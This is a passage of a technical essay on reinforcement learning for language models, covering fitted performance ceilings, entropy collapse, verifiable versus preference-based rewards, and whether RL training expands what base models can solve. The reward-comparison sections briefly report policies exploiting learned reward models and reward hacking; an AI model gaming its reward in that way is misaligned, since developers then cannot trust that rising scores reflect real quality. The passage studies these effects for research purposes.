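Khatri and colleagues combined their best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then tested it by undoing one choice at a time and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had the same performance ceiling to within the margin of error, and they differed mainly in how quickly they improved.

Undoing the precision change, which had earlier added nine points, made little difference to the 8B model but hurt Scout. Going back to the DAPO loss also gave a similar ceiling. When the team refitted the curves with one ceiling for all versions, the steepness $B$ was 1.77 with DAPO and 2.01 with CISPO.

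So some of the low ceilings in the first round of experiments probably came from faults in the recipe, and more than one repair could fix them. Most of those first runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The baseline became unstable soon after that point, when the length limit cut off more than 10% of its answers. A ceiling of 0.52 for a recipe like that is an extrapolation to amounts of compute at which the recipe might not work at all. The ceiling of 0.645 is much better supported, because the run reached it.

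Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about which choices affect the ceiling. In their abstract, they list curriculum, meaning which problems the model sees and when, among the details that change speed without materially moving the ceiling. But in the main text, they report that dropping problems the model had already mastered raised the ceiling. The abstract they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 still has the old wording. They also write in the main text that the two methods they compared for overlapping generation with training reach similar ceilings, but in an appendix they call this choice one of the very few that shift the ceiling.

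The experiments give good evidence that a fixed recipe has a ceiling, but weaker evidence about what determines that ceiling. They don't explain why a policy with a working checker and plenty of compute would stop improving at 65%.

### Paying for reward with variety

The best-known explanation comes from *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Entropy measures how undecided the policy is about its next token:

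$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, and the average runs over the positions in the policy's answers. If two tokens are equally likely, $H$ is 0.69. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, it is 0.33, and if the policy is certain it is zero.

Cui and colleagues found that entropy drops sharply early in training and the score rises as it does. Without any measure to protect entropy, they could describe the relationship with one formula:

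$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The term $e^H$ is roughly the number of options the policy is choosing between: 2 for the even split, 1.38 for the 90–10 split and 1 when the policy is certain. By the formula, the score rises by a fixed amount each time this number falls by one. With invented values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is 0.40 at the even split and 0.52 at 90–10. It stops rising at $b - a$, or 0.60, when the policy is certain, because $e^H$ cannot fall below 1.

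RL compute doesn't appear in this formula. More training helps only while entropy can still fall, and most of the fall happens early. Cui and colleagues studied eleven open models from four families and found that the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the eventual performance gain. Using values of $a$ and $b$ from the first 36 steps, they predicted scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

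Entropy falls because the tokens the policy makes most likely usually lead to correct answers. Suppose the policy gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. If the likely token leads to a correct answer, the update might move the split to 95–5, and entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If the unlikely token succeeds, the update might move the split to 80–20, and entropy rises to 0.50. The net change depends on the covariance between a token's probability under the policy and how much better than average the resulting answer is. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so updates kept reinforcing tokens that were already likely and the policy gradually stopped sampling others.

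A small share of tokens accounts for much of the covariance, so they proposed two remedies aimed at those tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a few of them out of each update. KL-Cov keeps them in, but penalises the policy for changing their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running both methods in an open-source training library, includes these results for a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
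|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher (an earlier remedy) | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO by an average of 6.4 points across seven maths benchmarks on this model, but by only 2.0 points on a 7B model. When GRPO's entropy had stopped falling, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher.

These results count against the idea that running out of entropy sets a fixed ceiling. If changing how a few tokens are treated in each update can add 15 points on AIME 2024, the level at which plain GRPO gets stuck is specific to that algorithm. Cui and colleagues would agree, since they present the formula as a reason to manage entropy. But they also report that $a$ and $b$ stay the same for a given model across three RL algorithms, which implies that the choice of algorithm doesn't move the ceiling. Khatri and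 colleagues found that it can move the ceiling, at least for unstable recipes. Their starting recipe already used the looser limit that Clip-higher introduced to protect entropy, so the formula may not have applied to it.

### Does entropy predict the plateau?

Several other groups have seen scores stall as entropy runs out. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO had lost most of its entropy by around step 175, and its test score levelled off at about the same point. A run that kept entropy stable continued to improve. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that runs whose entropy collapsed early generally ended with worse test scores.

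Researchers disagree about whether the simplest remedy for entropy collapse works, which is to add a bonus to the loss for keeping entropy up. Skywork's team found that a larger bonus prevented the collapse and improved test results, but Cui and colleagues found the standard bonus ineffective. In *On Entropy Control*, a run with an ordinary bonus became erratic and stalled along with GRPO, while a bonus that adapted during training worked. An adaptive bonus also did well in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which used the model's entropy on 1,000 prompts before training as a floor. Entropy fell sharply at first, then recovered and hovered around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising until it passed that of the run without the floor.

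That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a policy can gain reward only by losing entropy. If that were true, its score shouldn't rise while its entropy stays the same.

Part of the early fall in entropy may also be harmless, because a policy loses variety it doesn't need when it stops following reasoning that leads to wrong answers. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) divides a GRPO run on a 7B model into a rising stage, when performance improves quickly and entropy falls, and a plateau, when performance improves only marginally. During the rising stage, entropy fell considerably faster in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

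Khatri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against using entropy to forecast performance. Their runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per step had almost identical entropy at each step, yet the run with the larger batch did much better on outside benchmarks throughout training.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compares methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and reaches a similar conclusion. The ranking of methods by final score didn't match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still got 71.0% on MATH500 with the 7B model, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

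Clip-Cov, one of the remedies tested in the same experiments, had the best average of any method on the 3B model. But on the 7B model, its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every answer then failed, which left the policy almost nothing to learn from. Someone who saw only the last part of that run would see scores flat near zero as compute rose.

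Low entropy is therefore a reasonable warning sign, and in some recipes losing entropy probably does cause the plateau. But entropy is a poor measure of where the ceiling is, because a policy can stall while it still has entropy left, or keep improving without losing any. Khatri and colleagues' main ceiling of 0.645 also comes from a recipe that already included protection against collapse.

### Two curves through the same points

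All of this assumes the fitted ceilings are roughly right, and the invented example from earlier shows why that's risky. Its scores at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours are 0.322, 0.430 and 0.538, so each doubling adds 0.108. A researcher who stopped at 4,000 hours could fit a log-linear trend perfectly to the three points and predict 0.646 at 8,000 hours and 0.754 at 16,000, but the sigmoid that generated them gives 0.589 and 0.604.

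Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran this test on real models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding tasks. They fitted a sigmoid and a log-linear curve to each model's benchmark scores over the first 200 steps. Then they continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute, to see which curve better predicted the later scores.

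Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and log-linear curves were often almost indistinguishable. For the maths model on AIME 2024, the sigmoid explained 98.1% of the variation in scores and the log-linear curve 98.2%. After step 200, the maths model stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The maths-and-code model fell further and further below that forecast, and the sigmoid better predicted its later scores on MATH500, AIME, the planning benchmark ACPBench and the overall average.

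The model whose curve flattened had been improving faster. On AIME 2024, its log-linear slope was about 6.6 points per doubling of compute, compared with 3.9 for the maths model, and by step 200 it had reached 46.2%, compared with 33.1%. Its steeper early trend was less reliable to extrapolate, perhaps because the model was further along its curve.

The fitted ceilings from these runs look much shakier than those of Khatri and colleagues:

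| Model and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, compute in GPU-hours | Ceiling, compute in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Maths, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Maths and code, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Maths and code, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

The ceilings of 100% are the highest the fit allowed. For the maths model on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the sigmoid's midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours, which means only that the scores hadn't begun to level off. In the last row, the ceiling drops by more than ten points when the researchers measure compute in steps instead of hours, although the model and its scores are the same. In the row above, the step-based ceiling is slightly lower than a score the model had already reached. Cheng and colleagues write that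 such values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

They also offer a theoretical reason why both curves fit so well. In their simplified model, RL mainly raises the probability that the policy picks a strategy that works. Over a limited stretch of training, both formulas closely approximate how that probability and the resulting score change. The bound on the error shrinks with the square of the range, so halving the range cuts the bound to about a quarter. Their proof covers a single training problem and assumes that the policy has already learned to carry out each strategy as well as it ever will. But if the model is even roughly right, either curve should fit well over a limited range, so a good fit is very weak evidence of how the score will change beyond that range.

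### How far a forecast can reach

Meta reports that Muse Spark's scores on its training problems rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but this is evidence only about the range of compute Meta covered. The maths-and-code model's scores also followed a nearly straight line before their growth slowed. To make the case against a ceiling, a developer would have to publish a run that goes well past the point where a fitted sigmoid bends, with scores that stay on the line.

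A claim that there is a ceiling needs just as much evidence. Quoting $A$ from a sigmoid fitted to the middle of a run proves nothing. The run has to continue until the sigmoid and straight-line forecasts diverge, and the sigmoid has to predict the later scores better. Khatri and colleagues' 100,000-hour run comes closest to this standard, because its scores levelled off. It supports a ceiling of about 0.65 for one 8B model on one set of maths problems, but not a general limit on verification-based training, since a larger model in the same study had a fitted ceiling of 0.71.

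That result is also compatible with Reflection's report that Beam's scores were still climbing when its run ended. Beam is much bigger than Khatri and colleagues' 8B model, and it made only a little over 100 attempts per training environment, while the 8B model averaged about 290 per problem. By that rough count, Beam had repeated its training material far less, so its scores could easily have still been rising toward a ceiling of their own.

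These forecasts have been tested only slightly beyond the compute range used to fit them. Khatri and colleagues checked theirs at twice the fitted compute for the 8B model and just under three times for Scout. Cheng and colleagues checked theirs at nearly twice the fitted compute, and the forecasts held up well for maths but were unreliable for coding and planning. Neither group has tested a forecast for another tenfold increase in RL compute, let alone the millionfold increase in Ord's estimate.

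## Comparisons of the two kinds of reward on the same tasks

Gao and colleagues' preference curves rise and then fall, while Khatri and colleagues' verification curve flattens near 65%. The curves can't be drawn on one chart because their axes differ. Gao's group plotted the score from a gold reward model against how far the policy had moved, measured by KL divergence, while Khatri's group plotted accuracy on maths problems against GPU-hours.

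There is no general way to convert KL divergence into GPU-hours. In *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute reports training a 70-billion-parameter model on checkable rewards for 60 hours on 48 GPUs, which is 2,880 GPU-hours. The KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout, probably because of a low learning rate. That run would be well along Khatri's GPU-hours axis but near zero on Gao's KL axis. The starting model matters too, since on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a weaker one had to move further in KL than a stronger one to reach the same reward.

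The experiments also used different base models, RL algorithms and test questions. Gao's group worked in 2022, two years before o1 made long chains of reasoning common, while Khatri's policies could generate 14,000 tokens or more per answer. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the curves, so a fair comparison has to change only the reward.

### Adding preference scores to a checker

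The Allen Institute came close to such a comparison in 2024. The team took a model that had already been through DPO and trained it with PPO on the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, for about 100,000 answers, or 13 passes through the data. Some runs used only the checker, which gave 10 points for a correct answer. Others added a preference-trained reward model's score to those points. The team tried six strengths of KL penalty with each kind of reward.

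The checker alone did better on GSM8K than the checker plus the reward model's scores, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. The team advises leaving the scores out. But no run in this comparison used the reward model alone, so the result doesn't show where preference training would have stopped improving. The result also depends on how the two rewards are scaled against each other.

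Starting PPO's value model from a reward model gave the best GSM8K scores. So the reward model had learned something relevant to maths, even though adding its scores to the reward worked poorly.

Checkable rewards didn't prevent overoptimisation either. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting model grew, its average over all benchmarks usually fell, though in one set of runs the policy that moved furthest had the best average. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. A maths checker doesn't reward the policy for keeping abilities that the checker doesn't test. The team chose a more balanced checkpoint from before the end of a 520 GPU-hour run. It scored 87.6% on GSM8K, up from 84.3% for the DPO model it started from, but the overall average rose only from 64.4 to 64.8 and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

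### DeepSeek's short preference stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for avoiding learned reward models on maths, code and logic. DeepSeek had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward models would have required more compute and complicated the pipeline. The main text presents these reasons as drawn from experience and doesn't include a run comparing the two kinds of reward.

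DeepSeek had no checker for general prompts and used preference rewards for them, but only for the last 400 steps. To train its helpfulness reward model, it had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judge each pair of answers four times in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones.

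The journal version, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives scores before and after each stage:

| Benchmark | Reasoning-focused RL stage | Final stage, both kinds of reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 59.0 to 74.0 | 78.1 to 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 to 63.5 | 64.6 to 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,534 to 1,687 | 1,746 to 2,029 |
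| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 50.1 to 55.8 | 62.1 to 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.0 to 73.2 | 75.6 to 92.3 |

Reasoning-focused RL improved maths and code but had little effect on chat. The final stage mainly improved chat. Its gains in maths and code were described as marginal, which is hard to reconcile with a 283-point rise in the Codeforces rating. Checkable rewards were used throughout that stage, so they may have produced the rise.

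The chat gains are large for so little preference training, but they may overstate how well the method works. DeepSeek used the Arena-Hard prompt format to label the reward model's training pairs, so the reward model learned to predict something close to what that benchmark measures. The two rewards also applied to different prompts. The table shows that each kind of reward mostly improved what it was aimed at, which is little evidence of whether one has a higher ceiling.

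### One set of problems, several rewards

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Besides the hard-to-check maths problems, on which their reasoning judges did well, they trained Qwen3 1.7B on 3,000 problems whose answers a rule can check. One of the rewards was Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each, for a total of at most 256,000 answers, or about 85 per problem. The team used 64 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs but reports no running times.

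The starting policy averaged 35.2 on five maths competitions. After training, the averages were:

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, direct score | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Math-Verify | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Trained 32B judge, no reference answers | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained 32B judge, with reference answers | 40.9 | 43.2 |

On the easy-to-check problems, training with the checker gave a score 2.3 points higher than training with the preference-trained reward model. The real gap may be larger, because almost all of the reward model's gain came from one competition, HMMT24, where many of the reported scores are suspiciously round. On the other four competitions, the average score rose from 38.2 to 38.3 with the reward model and to 42.9 with the checker.

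The checker lost its advantage on the hard-to-check problems. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to less accurate rewards, since Math-Verify often fails to recognise correct answers that are complicated expressions.

Training with the judge worked better than training with the checker on both sets, so a learned reward isn't always worse. But this judge was trained on correctness labels, and it is a 32-billion-parameter model that can assess the working as well as the final answer. It could be giving the 1.7-billion-parameter policy information that a comparison of final answers can't. Also, 1,000 steps may be too few for the policy to start exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

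The direct-scoring reward model Athene lowered the policy's maths average, but in a separate experiment on 1,000 real chatbot prompts it raised a creative-writing score from 6.9 to 15.8. The judge in that experiment raised the score slightly less.

Earlier work found that Qwen models improve on the MATH benchmark even when the rewards are random or wrong, so *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a Llama model for its maths experiments. A gain of a point or two on Qwen is therefore weak evidence that the reward contained useful information. This effect can't explain all of Aggarwal and colleagues' results, because Athene made the policy worse and the same conclusions held on an 8B model based on Llama.

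### Writing and mixed rewards

Some experiments only appear to compare the two kinds of reward. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as RL with verifiable rewards, but the task is creative writing and the reward comes from a judge trained on about 10,000 pairs of preferred and rejected texts, so this is preference-based training with a reward model that reasons. Qwen3-32B-Base improved more steadily and showed less reward hacking when trained with this judge than with a conventional reward model. But the two runs also used different RL algorithms, and another reward model scored the results, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

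Mixing a checker with a reward model could in principle combine reliable verdicts with finer grading. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) proposes tying the reward to a rule-based check and using reward-model scores to give graded feedback on harder cases, such as partly correct answers. The Allen Institute's noisier averages suggest that how developers combine the two matters a great deal.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a mixture of two rewards did worse than either reward alone, though neither was based on preferences. The experiment trained a 494-million-parameter model on GSM8K, with five answers per problem. Rewarding only the reasoning process gave the best accuracy, 63.7%. Giving the process 10% of the weight and the final answer 90% was the worst of the five options. A poor result from one mixture therefore doesn't show that either reward is useless.

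None of these experiments trains one policy with a checker and another with a preference-trained reward model on the same problems until both stop improving, let alone at several model sizes. Hou and colleagues tested several sizes but did not train with a true checker. Shen and colleagues compared rewards over thousands of steps, but on different tasks. The available results compare the policy's gains in short runs, and the argument about ceilings still relies heavily on theory.

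### Estimating a reward and finding an answer

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a problem of statistical estimation. Every answer has a hidden reward that nobody observes, and each comparison is a noisy clue about the difference between two of these rewards. In a simple version, a language model turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top\phi(x,y)$. Then

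$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(\eta^\top[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)]\big)$$

and finding the weights $\eta$ is an ordinary logistic regression. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 4,096 weights to find.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time. The true gap between their rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 with 100 votes and 0.065 with 1,000. Training the policy for longer adds no votes, so it doesn't change this error.

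The formula uses only differences between answers, so if the answers in every pair are alike in some respect, the comparisons can't determine its weight. A policy that starts to vary in that respect gets a reward based on a guess. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that most of the decline came from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

If the checker is sound, any answer it accepts is known to be correct, so no estimation is needed. The difficulty is getting the policy to produce such an answer, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^G$.

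*Cooper* (2025) tested three reward models that judged maths answers without a reference answer, and their accuracies were between 47% and 53%. Math-Verify reached 79.9%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers with a reference reached 89.4%. Much of the difficulty in estimating correctness therefore seems to come from not having the reference answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Before training, the model's answers matched the reference exactly only 9.2% of the time. The paper compared a reward for exact matches alone with two rewards that gave partial credit. The three rewards raised the average exact-match rate to between 27.1% and 30.7% at the same point in training. The exact-match reward came last with every random seed, even though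 exact matches were the measure of performance. One plausible explanation, which the paper proposes but doesn't establish, is that partial credit separates better answers from worse ones when all of them fail.

### What ten times the compute would buy

For verification, the simplest prediction comes from the formula for at least one success:

| Chance of success per attempt | In 64 attempts | In 640 attempts |
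|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.006% | 0.06% |

With ten times as many attempts, the policy can learn from problems it solves about a tenth as often. The extra attempts are mostly wasted on the easy problems in the top row and the nearly impossible ones in the bottom row. If the training set has the same number of problems in each tenfold band of difficulty, each tenfold increase in compute makes the same number of new problems learnable. This would produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis, like those in OpenAI's charts. The line flattens when the set has no more problems that extra compute could make learnable.

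The table leaves out the effect of learning itself. Learning to solve easier problems can make the policy more likely to solve harder ones, so progress could be faster than the table implies. But if the policy's answers become less varied, unusual solutions become rarer and progress slows.

For training on preferences, the effect of a tenfold increase depends on how far the run has already gone and on whether the developer buys more compute or more comparisons. Under Gao and colleagues' RL law with no KL penalty, a run that has gone a tenth of the way to the peak has a third of the peak reward, so ten times the compute would triple its gain. For a run already at the peak, the same increase would take true quality far below its level before training. Nobody has tested the formula over that range, so only the direction of that prediction is of much use. If the developer instead increased the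 number of comparisons from 100,000 to 1 million, the formula from Aouad and colleagues would raise the highest possible gain by about 14% in the earlier example.

The two accounts also predict different patterns at a plateau. If errors in the estimated reward are the cause, the training reward should keep rising after an independent measure of quality has stalled, as Gao's and Hou's groups found. If the policy can't find better answers, and the checker is sound, the training reward should level off too. A developer can check for this difference in a single run, without comparing several model sizes.

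## Whether training adds abilities the base model lacked

In verification-based training, a model learns only from answers it produces, which *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) treats as a key bottleneck. If training can only make existing correct answers more frequent, the trained model can at best solve on its first attempt every problem the base model could solve in many attempts. Performance can exceed that ceiling if training can also add abilities the base model lacked.

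Coverage can even shrink while accuracy improves. Suppose a test has one easy problem, which the base model solves with probability 0.5, and one hard problem, which it solves with probability 0.01. After training, the model solves the easy problem with probability 0.9 and never solves the hard one. These are the average chances of at least one success in $k$ attempts:

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 5 | 64 | 1,024 |
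|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.255 | 0.488 | 0.509 | 0.737 | 1.000 |
| Trained model | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The trained model is well ahead with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with five. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only the easy one.

Training can cause this loss without penalising a correct answer to the hard problem. The base model has only an 8% chance of solving that problem at least once in a group of eight attempts, so the problem usually contributes nothing to GRPO's updates. But updates for the easy problem change parameters that both problems depend on.

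### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in maths, programming and visual reasoning. For maths, they mainly compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with versions that another team had trained with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training sets. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

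They also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it at intervals on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

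Coverage fell slowly but steadily. Some of the later decline may come from overfitting, because 450 steps of 128 problems amount to about 29 passes through the training set. After step 150, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems.

Even if the base model's coverage is the ultimate ceiling on accuracy, something else slowed training long before accuracy reached it. In this run, pass@1 on the test problems was rising by about one point per 150 steps when it reached 28%, yet the base model could solve 69% of them in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all of them left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256.

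The trained models also solved few problems that the base models couldn't. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, another trained model solved one problem that its base model didn't and failed to solve four that its base model did.

Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. But the method requires a stronger model, so it can't help a developer whose model is already the best available.

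### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model that makes a thousand attempts at a maths problem may find the answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct.

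One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that another team had trained with DAPO, and used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to check each chain of reasoning several times. The base model caught up with enough attempts when only the final answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little on MATH500, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

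This is good evidence that pass@k overstates base models' ability on AIME, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Yue and colleagues had read the reasoning for the hardest problems their models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain why the base models caught up on code, where an answer has to pass every unit test. The newer evidence also depends on an AI judge, which might reject a base model's answer for skipping steps even if a mathematician would accept it.

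Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that GRPO favours sound reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely than unsound reasoning to reach the right answer. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's attempts are sound, and let $q_s$ and $q_u$ be the chances of a right answer from sound and unsound reasoning. With $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the reward, the average advantages are

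$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(q_s-q_u)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } -\frac{p\,(q_s-q_u)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose 30% of a base model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the correct answer 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. After rewards are normalized by their mean and standard deviation, sound attempts average +0.87 and unsound ones −0.37, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But if the base model never reasons soundly, training has no sound attempts to reinforce. The proof explains how training makes a base model's existing sound reasoning more reliable, which is compatible with the view that training adds nothing new.

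In a repeat of the DAPO training, the stricter score on AIME 2024 improved notably within the first 20 steps. A gain that early looks more like the model using reasoning it already had than learning something new.

### Longer training on weaker subjects

Short training runs on maths alone may give a model little opportunity to develop new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for much longer, starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset its reference model so that the policy could keep changing. They reported that the longer training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, especially in areas where it had been weak.

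Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, checked this question by question. Their team included four of the ProRL authors. For each model of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they made at least 1,024 attempts per question and counted the questions that only the trained model or only its starting model solved:

| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|
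| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), maths | 9 | 62 | 1,349 |
| ProRL 1.5B (version 2), other subjects | 39 | 113 | 1,039 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |

Some of these changes are luck. If two models each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a question on any one attempt, and each gets 1,000 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and the same chance that only the second does. Because luck is as likely to produce a gain as a loss, it could easily explain Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

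ProRL did better on some kinds of puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, although the base and trained models both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets, the trained model still outperformed the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

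More training doesn't reliably help either. In another run, Wu and colleagues found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training but ended below its starting level.

### What the theory rules out

A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, any base model can produce any answer that fits within its length limit. Training can't make an impossible answer possible. Wu and colleagues therefore define coverage by what a model is likely to produce in a given number of attempts. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a question on each attempt has only a 0.8% chance of solving it at least once in 8,192 attempts.

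For the KL-penalised objective that both kinds of training started from, the best possible policy has an exact formula. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, this policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every training problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 22,000:

| Base model's chance of success | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
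| Ideal policy's chance of success | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% | 0 |

The ideal policy never becomes less likely to solve a training problem. Yet the coverage of Yue and colleagues' model fell even on its own training problems. That loss must come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal, such as sampling only a few attempts per problem and using the same parameters for every problem, so higher accuracy doesn't inevitably reduce coverage.

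Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer a more precise measure of what a base model makes possible. They imagine a target policy $\pi$ that does the task well, and ask how often its answers are at least $N$ times less likely under the pretrained model $\hat\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A lower value means better coverage. If the target policy writes a proof 20% of the time and the pretrained model writes it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 200, so the pretrained model does not cover that proof at $N = 100$ but does at $N = 1{,}000$.

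They prove that good coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. If 5% of the target's answers are missing at $N$, picking the best of roughly $N$ answers loses 5% of the target's success rate, up to a constant factor. For reinforcement learning methods like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

Coverage in both papers depends on the number of attempts, and more RL compute lets a policy learn from rarer solutions. So even if training only reinforces what the base model can already do, the base model's pass@256 doesn't set a fixed ceiling on performance.

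### Gains and losses from the same training

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also includes coverage results. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at each problem with Qwen3-14B before training, after training on maths, and after training on maths and code:

| Benchmark | Pass@1, before and after maths | Pass@1024, before and after maths | Pass@1024, after maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 to 87.1 | 97.8 to 96.6 | 95.8 |
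| AIME 2024 | 15.7 to 33.5 | 90.0 to 83.3 | 86.7 |
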